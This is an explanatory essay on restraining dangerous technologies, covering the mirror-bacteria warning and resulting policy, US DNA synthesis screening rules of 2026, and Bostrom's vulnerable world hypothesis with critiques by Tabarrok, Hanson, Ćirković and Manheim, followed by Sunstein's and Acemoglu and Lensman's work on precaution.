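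Several of the signatories had once hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, according to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024). They saw it as a distant goal and at first doubted that it was possible. As the technology improved and they looked harder at the risks, they decided against it. Their warning is more credible because they gave up an ambition of their own.

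The *Science* paper recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. This is the strong form of the precautionary principle. The signatories also considered engineered safeguards insufficient, because a safeguard like the weakened bacteria of Asilomar might fail or somebody might remove it.

### Objections to the warning

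The plainest objection is that the danger is hypothetical. Nobody has exposed an animal to a mirror bacterium, so the forecast depends on what scientists know about mirror molecules and ordinary infections. Immune systems might cope better than the signatories expect, or the bacteria might starve. But testing the forecast directly would mean making the organism, which could escape during the first experiment. Even if disaster is unlikely, a small but real chance of an irreversible catastrophe is a good reason not to make mirror bacteria, since very little would be lost by giving them up now.

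A ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice more benefits if it also stopped work on mirror molecules. Enzymes in the body break these molecules down slowly, so mirror-image drugs could last longer than ordinary ones. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, adds that studying mirror molecules might help explain how life works at its most basic level. Mirror bacteria could in principle make mirror-image drugs cheaply. Supporters of a ban reply that chemists can make mirror molecules without living cells, and that the molecules cannot multiply by themselves. Sunstein's objection that strict precaution forbids every option is weak here, because most of the benefits are available without the organism.

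Deciding how early to stop is harder, because research towards a mirror cell passes through several useful stages. The most disputed is a mirror ribosome, a working mirror-image copy of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. It could produce mirror-image medicines in quantity, but it would also solve one of the main problems in making a mirror cell. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping research on mirror molecules.

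Deciding where to draw the line in mirror-life research resembles the problem the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants faced when they separated safe atomic work from dangerous work. A ban on only complete mirror cells would let laboratories come within a step or two of making one, leaving others little time to react if somebody went further. A much earlier ban would give up medicines to prevent something that may be decades away. Banning complete cells now and reviewing each intermediate stage looks like a reasonable compromise, provided someone has the authority to stop work that gets too close to a complete cell.

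### From a warning to policy

After the paper appeared, its authors helped organise meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and at the University of Manchester in 2025, and the organisers planned another meeting in Singapore. The fund also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the science, the risks and benefits, and possible rules for the stages leading to a mirror cell. The National Academies' proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record the participants' discussions and are not an official finding that mirror life is dangerous.

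In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Experts at a British government roundtable also recommended preventing their creation, and several philanthropic funders announced they would not pay for attempts. In 2026 the UN's Scientific Advisory Board called for countries to agree on "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible, and policy organisations in the United States and China issued a joint statement supporting national and international safeguards, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. None of these statements binds a government.

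The American funding policy of July 2026 goes further, though only in a footnote that lists the "creation of mirror organisms" among the ways of making a biological agent more harmful. Federal agencies therefore may not pay for such work, but a private laboratory could still attempt it.

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, another RAND report (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), recommends starting on laws and treaties now because they take years to negotiate. It treats countermeasures as a limited fallback. Bostrom's strategy of developing defences first would be hard to follow here because, although doctors might give people a drug, nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

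### Restraint before and after the work begins

The rules on altered viruses interrupted ongoing work. Laboratories had staff, grants and half-finished experiments, and they could point to vaccines or treatments that a ban might delay. The signatories of the mirror-life warning believed that nobody was trying to create mirror bacteria, so their proposal threatened almost no one's job. The Collingridge dilemma predicts this difference, since it holds that a technology becomes harder to control once it is established.

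The mirror-life proposal also has a clearer target, because a cell that grows and divides and is made of mirror-image molecules is easy to distinguish from an ordinary one. Scientists alter viruses in thousands of ways, with dangers that range from trivial to grave. But virologists have more evidence, since they can compare an altered virus with its parent and count accidents in existing laboratories. Adamala's group could do neither for mirror bacteria.

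The agreement on mirror life is impressive for such an early stage, but it has met little resistance so far. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, has said that nearly everyone agrees that creating mirror life is "a very, very bad idea". That consensus will be harder to maintain if a company builds a profitable medicine business on mirror ribosomes. Commercial pressure is likely to matter more than any military temptation, because a state that released mirror bacteria could not keep them away from its own people and crops.

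### Screening orders for DNA

Funding rules do not stop someone who needs no grant, but that person would still need DNA to build a dangerous virus from its published genetic code. Laboratories usually order DNA from specialised companies, which can check who the customer is and compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous germs and toxins. Like inspections of nuclear fuel, this screening is a form of monitoring, and it is much narrower than the surveillance Bostrom has defended.

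Nucleic acid screening in the United States was voluntary at first. The government published guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2024 it required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy only from companies that screened. The executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace that requirement within 90 days, but they took a year and a half.

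The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. A supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of the genetic code), report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, which suppliers previously vouched for themselves. New benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

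Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy but pointed out that someone could split an order among suppliers to avoid notice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the many synthesisers that laboratories already own, which the rules do not cover. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*, quotes both. Screening looks for known dangerous sequences, so it would probably do little against mirror life, whose danger comes from the handedness of its molecules.

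The biggest gap is again privately funded work. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, write in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Suppliers that do screen then have to compete with cheaper ones that don't. A universal requirement would remove that price advantage, which helps explain why DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation helped organise the letter (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

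A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would require gene synthesis companies to screen orders, and the House has a similar bill. Congress has passed neither. The European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology legislation, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American laboratories. That would work best while a few large suppliers dominate the market. If cheap synthesisers from unregulated manufacturers become common, suppliers will have fewer orders to screen.

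## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its critics, 2019–2026

Screening DNA orders can work as long as a dangerous project needs something that only a few companies sell. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if someone could build a weapon of mass destruction without any such product. He had proposed policies for particular dangers in his 2002 paper, but he now asked what sort of world could survive any dangerous invention, including one that nobody had foreseen.

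Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects, and black ones by default destroy the civilisation that draws them. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

### Easy nukes

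An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Bostrom imagined that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In this scenario, Leo Szilard makes the discovery in 1933 and, as he did in real life, asks his colleagues to stop publishing. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret.

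Bostrom imagines that Szilard convinces the American government, which shuts down university physics. The expelled physicists wonder what the secret is, some work it out, and some of those tell their friends. Physicists abroad discover it for themselves. After a few cities have been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, using paid informers, house raids and summary executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb any more.

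### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this phrase for a world like the present one, with three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
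- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts for over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918. In the Great Depression, world output fell by about 15% at most and mostly recovered within a few years.

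Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies. He thought even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also makes the remedies harder to justify, because humanity could recover from losing 15% of its people but might never escape a worldwide tyranny.

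### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as easy nukes, mass destruction becomes so easy that somebody in the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb. But if the same five people could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

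In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because its enemy could not find all its missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation, and each side would have been afraid to let the other strike first. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligence could create a similar vulnerability, because a developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

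A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many people each have a reason to do a little damage, and the combined damage is devastating. In the hypothetical case "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger in a technology that could cause devastation by accident. For example, a physics experiment might start a process that turns the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom reserves this type for bad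 luck, where even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead. If scientists knew about a risk but accepted it because they feared a rival, he would count the case as Type-2a.

### Restricting technology and changing motives

Bostrom considered four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thought the first two could make it only partly safe.

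In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could suppress dangerous technologies one by one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his argument that the sciences are so intertwined that "nothing less than a total elimination of all technological progress would suffice". Bostrom agrees that a general halt is unrealistic, and considers permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe.

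Bostrom does support giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. He also still favours differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. His metaphor of invention as drawing balls from an urn has to change to allow for this, since nobody can choose among balls whose colours come as a complete surprise. He therefore suggests that the balls have textures that give clues to their colour. But developing defences first mainly buys time, and it cannot solve the problem if destruction remains much easier than protection even when both are fully developed.

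Changing motives would help most against a Type-2a danger, because only a few governments would have to change. A safe first strike would be much less frightening if the two rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In a Type-2b case, billions of people would have to resist temptation. Bostrom imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it a fixed share of their income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt enough people. If people became so altruistic that only a 2% saving would tempt enough of them, that would prevent disaster only if the actual saving fell between 1% and 2%.

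Type-1 dangers are the hardest to reduce by changing motives, because so few attackers are needed. Suppose that a million people are capable of a devastating attack, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying one out in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Persuading half of these people never to attack would reduce this to about 39%, but an attack within ten years would still be more than 99% likely.

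In this illustration one attack is enough, but nobody knows how many a future technology would require. One person with a germ might be enough, while easy nukes might take several hundred people, each destroying a city. Bostrom argues that we should treat each tenfold range for the number required, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, as roughly equally likely. He concludes that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%.

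He does not show the calculation, which can be reconstructed as follows. Let N be the number of people who would attack, and K the number needed to devastate civilisation. Devastation follows if N is at least as large as K. If K could be anything from 1 to 10^D, with each power of ten equally likely, the probability of devastation is log₁₀(N) ÷ D. Halving N subtracts about 0.3 from its logarithm. With 1,000 attackers, the logarithm falls from 3 to 2.7, which cuts the risk by 10%. With a million attackers, it falls from 6 to 5.7, a cut of 5%. D does not affect these percentages as long as the range includes N.

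The result depends on how uncertain K is. If it were clear that an attack needed several hundred people, removing half of them could prevent it. Bostrom also makes an exception for the first years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Screening those specialists carefully could then reduce the risk considerably and give governments time to prepare more lasting measures.

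### Preventive policing

Bostrom also argued that more familiar measures would fall short. Censorship cannot stop other people from making the same discovery, controls on materials are useless if the ingredients are everywhere, and threats of punishment do not deter people willing to die. He concluded that to stop Type-1 attacks in general, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to catch anyone who started preparing one.

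They would also have to stop nearly every attempt. In the illustration with a million capable people, police who stopped 99% of attempts would reduce the yearly risk from 63% to about 1%, but the risk over a century would be about 63%. To keep the risk for the whole century to 1%, police would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

Uncertainty about K makes partial success look even less reassuring. Stopping 99% of attackers is like dividing N by 100, which lowers its base-10 logarithm by 2. This would cut the risk by two-thirds if there were 1,000 attackers, but by only a third if there were a million.

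Bostrom describes one possible form of such policing, a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use the system.

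Bostrom writes that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion, or about 1.2% of that year's world output of about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. His claim holds if world output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, which raises it to more than $130 trillion and lowers the share to about 0.8%. Economic growth and inflation since 2019 have lowered the share at market exchange rates to about 1%.

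The $140 itself is more doubtful, since Bostrom offers it as a supposition, not an estimate. It comes to 38 cents a day for the device, the data, the computing and the staff. The staff alone could be expensive, because even if the software wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, 8 billion people would produce more than 2 million false alarms a day. Bostrom expects savings on ordinary crime, courts and prisons to cover the cost, but this assumes governments would use the system for much more than preventing catastrophes.

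The cameras would also have to detect an attack while it was being prepared. Bostrom accepts that this depends on how long the preparation takes and whether it looks different from lawful activity. Someone assembling glass, metal and a battery in a forbidden pattern might be easy to spot, but a biologist growing bacteria might not be, because harmful and lawful work can look alike. Inspectors have trouble telling a vaccine plant from a weapons plant for the same reason.

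### Global governance

Even perfect policing at home cannot prevent a nuclear war, because the state itself is the danger. Bostrom thinks that stronger control over citizens might make Type-2a dangers worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda. Type-2a dangers therefore call for global governance that can make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to.

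Bostrom writes that the solution to a safe first strike "becomes trivial" with effective global governance. The world authority would order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them, or it might keep its own arsenal to deter breakout. But the solution is trivial only because he assumes effective governance already exists, and establishing it is the hard part. The Baruch Plan offered a similar scheme in 1946, and neither superpower would accept the other's terms.

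Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one person could make a germ that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its people would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refused because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates, and says other states would have grounds for complaint. For the hypothesis, he adds, it would be enough if one superpower could impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a version of this problem among its open research questions, namely how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable.

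The routes fit the four types roughly as follows.

| Type and example | Restricting technology | Changing motives | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: easy nukes | Buys time | Helps little, except while few people have the skill | Essential | Needed if some states refuse to police |
| Type-2a: safe first strike | Buys time | Could help a good deal | Helps little and may do harm | Essential |
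| Type-2b: worse global warming | Helps if clean alternatives arrive first | Helps in a narrow range of cases | Needed only if the damage is hard to observe | Essential where states would leave the effort to others |
| Type-0: surprising strangelets | Helps if someone suspects the danger | Does not help | Does not help by itself | Could stop others from rushing ahead while scientists check |

Bostrom says less about Type-0 than about the other types, so the Type-0 row partly extends his reasoning. Greater caution would help only if careless scientists did not follow the careful ones. He concludes that policing and governance together would make most vulnerabilities manageable, but not all.

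### Why build it in advance

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to introduce surveillance after a black ball appears. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and, the following week, a blogger explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might have days or hours to respond, while a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build.

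International agreement could take even longer. The danger of nuclear war was well known during the Cold War, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Diplomats have to explain the problem, answer objections, settle the details and set up institutions, and some countries may change their minds before the rest agree.

As a compromise, states could build the monitoring system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn the system on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it, and showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis.

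The argument about timing is convincing for a danger that arrives without warning, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to build, because a government can always imagine a faster danger that would need a stronger system. It also conflicts with Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, because a government that controls a complete surveillance system has a motive to keep it and the means to find anyone who wants to dismantle it.

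### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to want stronger policing and global governance, in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is, but he leaves open whether that reason outweighs the dangers. Readers often mistake this position for a recommendation to build the panopticon in the present world. Presenting the idea at a TED conference, he said that mass surveillance and global governance had "huge downsides and indeed massive risks", as Futurism reported.

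Bostrom is partly responsible for the misunderstanding. In the policy summary at the start of the paper, he writes that a general capacity to deal with cheap weapons of mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". A hurried reader could easily miss that this describes what complete protection would require. He suggests starting with much smaller steps, such as background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling everyone a synthesiser. The American screening rules of November 2026 go some way towards the last of these.

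### Tyranny as a catastrophe of its own

Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use perfect surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophes should reject the proposal because of these dangers.

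Tabarrok points out that states have caused the events that come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A world state strict enough to monitor everyone might face resistance from more than 15% of humanity, so killing its opponents could amount to devastation. Such a state would have reasons to hold back any invention that threatened its power. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, two of the technologies that most worry people who study catastrophic risk.

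He also objects that a government able to prevent a disaster might not do so. Many existing governments subsidise farming and fossil fuels in ways that harm the public, because the subsidies benefit small groups with political influence. A world government would have the same weakness on a larger scale, and no competitors to expose its mistakes.

One reader replied that Tabarrok was assuming that strong surveillance must be permanent and centralised, when a temporary system aimed at a few activities might be enough to get through a dangerous period. Tabarrok answered that no one, including Bostrom, had explained how to make such a government give its powers back. He seems right. The suggested safeguards, such as requiring several parties to consent, work only while those parties remain independent, and a ruler with access to everyone's conversations would be well placed to end that independence.

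The panopticon could still be the better choice in some cases. If easy nukes existed, life without surveillance might be impossible in any large city. But both options risk catastrophe, and people would have to estimate the probability of each with plenty of historical evidence about tyrannies and none about black balls.

### Tabarrok's case for open societies

Tabarrok's alternative is faster progress in free societies. He argues that a dangerous technology usually has several possible antidotes. Cheap vaccines, good masks or stronger immune systems could all protect people from an engineered germ without anyone watching the laboratories. If an urn contains one black ball and one antidote, and people draw one at a time, there is a 50% chance that the black ball comes out first. If they draw both together, they always have the antidote when the black ball appears. More researchers working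 at once should therefore make the world safer. Faster work would also shorten the wait for an antidote when the danger comes first.

This model's weakness is the step from discovering an antidote to using it. A terrorist has to release a germ only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. When a reader raised this point, Tabarrok answered that an antidote should by definition be cheap and powerful enough to counter a danger that appears at the same time. That definition answers the objection but leaves open whether such antidotes exist. Another reader noted that if vaccines would reliably save civilisation, the germ was never a Type-1 vulnerability.

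Tabarrok is more persuasive on the practical limits of regulation. Rules tend to restrain the people who obey them, so a ban on laser enrichment would stop companies that want fuel for power stations, but probably not North Korea. An imprecise rule could also delay research that would have produced an antidote.

Tabarrok tried to estimate the danger from the record so far. If humanity has made about a billion inventions without a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe per invention has stayed the same, then that chance has probably been very small. For a clean record to be about as likely as not, each group of 100,000 inventions would need about a 99.993% chance of causing no catastrophe. Yet he estimates that by 2200 people might be making 3 billion inventions a year, and at that level of safety the chance of getting through a single year would be only about 12%. He does not treat this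 as a forecast, but it shows that a long record without catastrophe gives little assurance if the rate of invention keeps rising.

### Hanson's doubts about the trend

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to a draft of Bostrom's paper. Hanson had never seen data to support the claim, made by people in the technology industry, that small groups could do more and more damage with things such as guns, germs and computers. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, had looked at the destructive power of historical weapons and also found no strong trend in the damage small groups can do; the most powerful weapons need large support teams.

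Bostrom could accept all of this, because the hypothesis concerns a future discovery that might break the pattern. A contagious germ would break it, since the damage would no longer depend on the size of the attacker's team. But individuals have not been growing steadily more dangerous, and that should affect how urgently governments act. If they had been, the case for accepting intrusive policing soon would be much stronger.

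Hanson also worried about reasoning from extreme cases. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and unlikely disasters may make bad policy in the same way, especially as equally extreme scenarios can be used to justify less government. He complained that Bostrom looked for new benefits of governance but barely discussed its drawbacks, which Bostrom considered well known, even though there could be undiscovered drawbacks too. Hanson preferred to improve how governments make decisions before giving them more power. Better decision-making would be useful whether or not the urn contains a black ball.

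### Looking into the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that Bostrom accepted too readily that invention is random. In his view, every technology develops through steps that engineers can explain, so researchers should be able to map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches. People could then choose not to develop the technologies Bostrom calls black balls. Ćirković compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to an owner who doesn't know how the parts fit together but is routine for a mechanic.

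The older cases give this some support. Szilard saw the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone could produce one, and Ćirković notes that Szilard had drawn inspiration from a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war. Biologists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them. Bostrom had also allowed for clues by giving the balls in his urn textures. But forecasts can also mislead badly, as they did with nanotechnology, where Drexler and Joy expected free-living replicators that engineers later decided they did not need.

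A good map of the easiest ways to destroy civilisation would also be dangerous, because it would be very useful to anyone who wanted to do so. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself increase risk by spreading harmful information. The mapmakers would face Szilard's problem of having to warn people about a discovery without revealing it.

In a second argument, Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule turns a significant number of people into would-be destroyers, so a surveillance state built to catch such people could create them. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković wants governments to resist totalitarianism and help radicalised people change their minds.

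The idea is plausible, although a novel cannot show how common such people are. Bostrom's arithmetic also implies that the effect would be small. If halving the number of attackers would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it would increase the risk by about as much, and a system that caught 99% of attackers would more than offset that. By the same arithmetic, Ćirković's programme to win over potential attackers would bring only a small benefit. His objection is much stronger against a clumsy system that oppresses everyone and catches few plotters.

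### The fragile world

These arguments all concern somebody drawing a black ball, but Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that civilisation could collapse without one, because white and grey balls can become dangerous as they accumulate. New technologies usually make production more efficient, but they often remove spare capacity and make people depend on more things that can fail. A traditional family farm needed draft animals, a blacksmith and the family's own labour, whereas a modern one may need satellites, computer chips, internet connections and software running on distant servers.

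If a system needs all its parts, and the parts fail independently with probabilities F₁, F₂ and so on, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…. A system with 100 such parts, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, has about a 63% chance of failing that year. Real systems have backups, but the backups may share a weakness that nobody has noticed. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same damaged factory.

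Manheim thinks that if technology keeps developing in this way, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse will eventually become almost certain, provided three conditions hold. People must be unable to go back to simpler methods, perhaps because they have scrapped the old equipment and forgotten how to use it. Failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up between them. Finally, failures must spread from one system to another or strike many at once. Companies have little reason to prevent this, because a bankrupt firm does not pay for the damage its failure does to everyone else.

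The word "inevitable" is too strong, because it holds only if all of these conditions last indefinitely. Manheim accepts that engineers have made computer networks robust by design, and that future societies might be rich enough to afford ample spare capacity or good enough at finding weak points to fix them in time. The hypothesis still shows a gap in Bostrom's remedies. Neither watching everyone nor making people kinder would help, because nobody in a fragile world is trying to cause harm. Global governance and restrictions on technology could both reduce the danger, but the most direct remedy is to invest in backups and in technologies that keep working when others fail. The faster progress Tabarrok favors could make matters worse if new systems spread before anyone understood how they depended on one another.

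## Research on when early restraint is justified and when it lasts

Bostrom and his critics argued about a danger nobody had seen. Economists and legal scholars have asked more generally when it is worth holding a technology back, and arms control researchers have studied which restraints last.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects that stopping a risky activity also creates risks, so the strong precautionary principle forbids regulators both to allow it and to stop it, and does not help them choose. For example, an agency that keeps a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment.

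Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they notice a new technology's harms more than its benefits. They tend to assume that nature is benign. They worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, which is one reason air travel alarms the public more than heat waves do.

Sachs replies that under the strong principle, firms know they must research the risks of their products. The principle also doesn't have to paralyse anyone, since drug regulators demand proof of safety and still approve drugs. But someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on what people lose by waiting.

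Sunstein (2006) proposed a narrower principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. If a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, he argued, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. A financial option gives its holder the right to trade later at a price fixed now, and people pay for it because they can wait for news before deciding. Similarly, a regulator who delays a technology gives up some benefits now to be able to prevent the harm later. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein also argued for special precautions against the worst outcomes, partly because politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

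Sunstein (2010), however, pointed out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. A patient's death while waiting for a drug is irreversible too, so the argument supports delay only when going ahead could do much greater lasting harm than waiting, and when people are likely to learn something by waiting. The argument also applies to the restraint itself. A pause with an end date preserves later choices, whereas a surveillance system like the one Bostrom described might remove them permanently.

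Suppose, for example, that a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If people adopt it, it will bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe and do irreversible damage worth 500 if it is dangerous. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Ten years of research would settle whether it is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits to 80. People would then adopt it only if it was safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 80 = 72.

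Waiting would still be better if the research were imperfect, as long as it never raised a false alarm and had more than a 36% chance of exposing a real danger. But if people could abandon the technology once it proved dangerous, limiting the damage to 50, adopting it now would be worth 90 − 5 = 85, and they should not wait.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), turns this reasoning into a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster, but nobody knows whether the new one will lead to a disaster. A disaster would do damage in every sector using the new technology, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because a more powerful tool does more harm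 when people misuse it. If years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

A sector should switch when its yearly gain is larger than the expected loss. In the simplest version, where the two technologies start out equally productive, this means:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. The current probability that a disaster is coming is μ, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The bracket adds up the present and future losses of a sector stuck with the new technology.

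Acemoglu and Lensman used plausible values of 20% for the initial probability of a disaster, 20 years for its average arrival time and one half for the chance of being trapped. They also assumed that the old technology grew by 2% a year, people discounted the future at 4%, and damage ranged from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grew by 2.6% a year, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully.

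At the start the new technology is no better than the old one, so switching gains nothing. In a sector where a disaster would do damage equal to three times output, the expected loss from the first year's use is about 96% of a year's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the yearly gain would be 13% of the old technology's output and the expected loss 44%. The gain exceeds the loss only after about 35 years. Sectors where a disaster would do less damage should switch earlier.

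The most surprising result is that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. When the new technology grew by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption took almost 60 years. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, and it also makes the distant future so valuable that a delay of a few years matters little by comparison.

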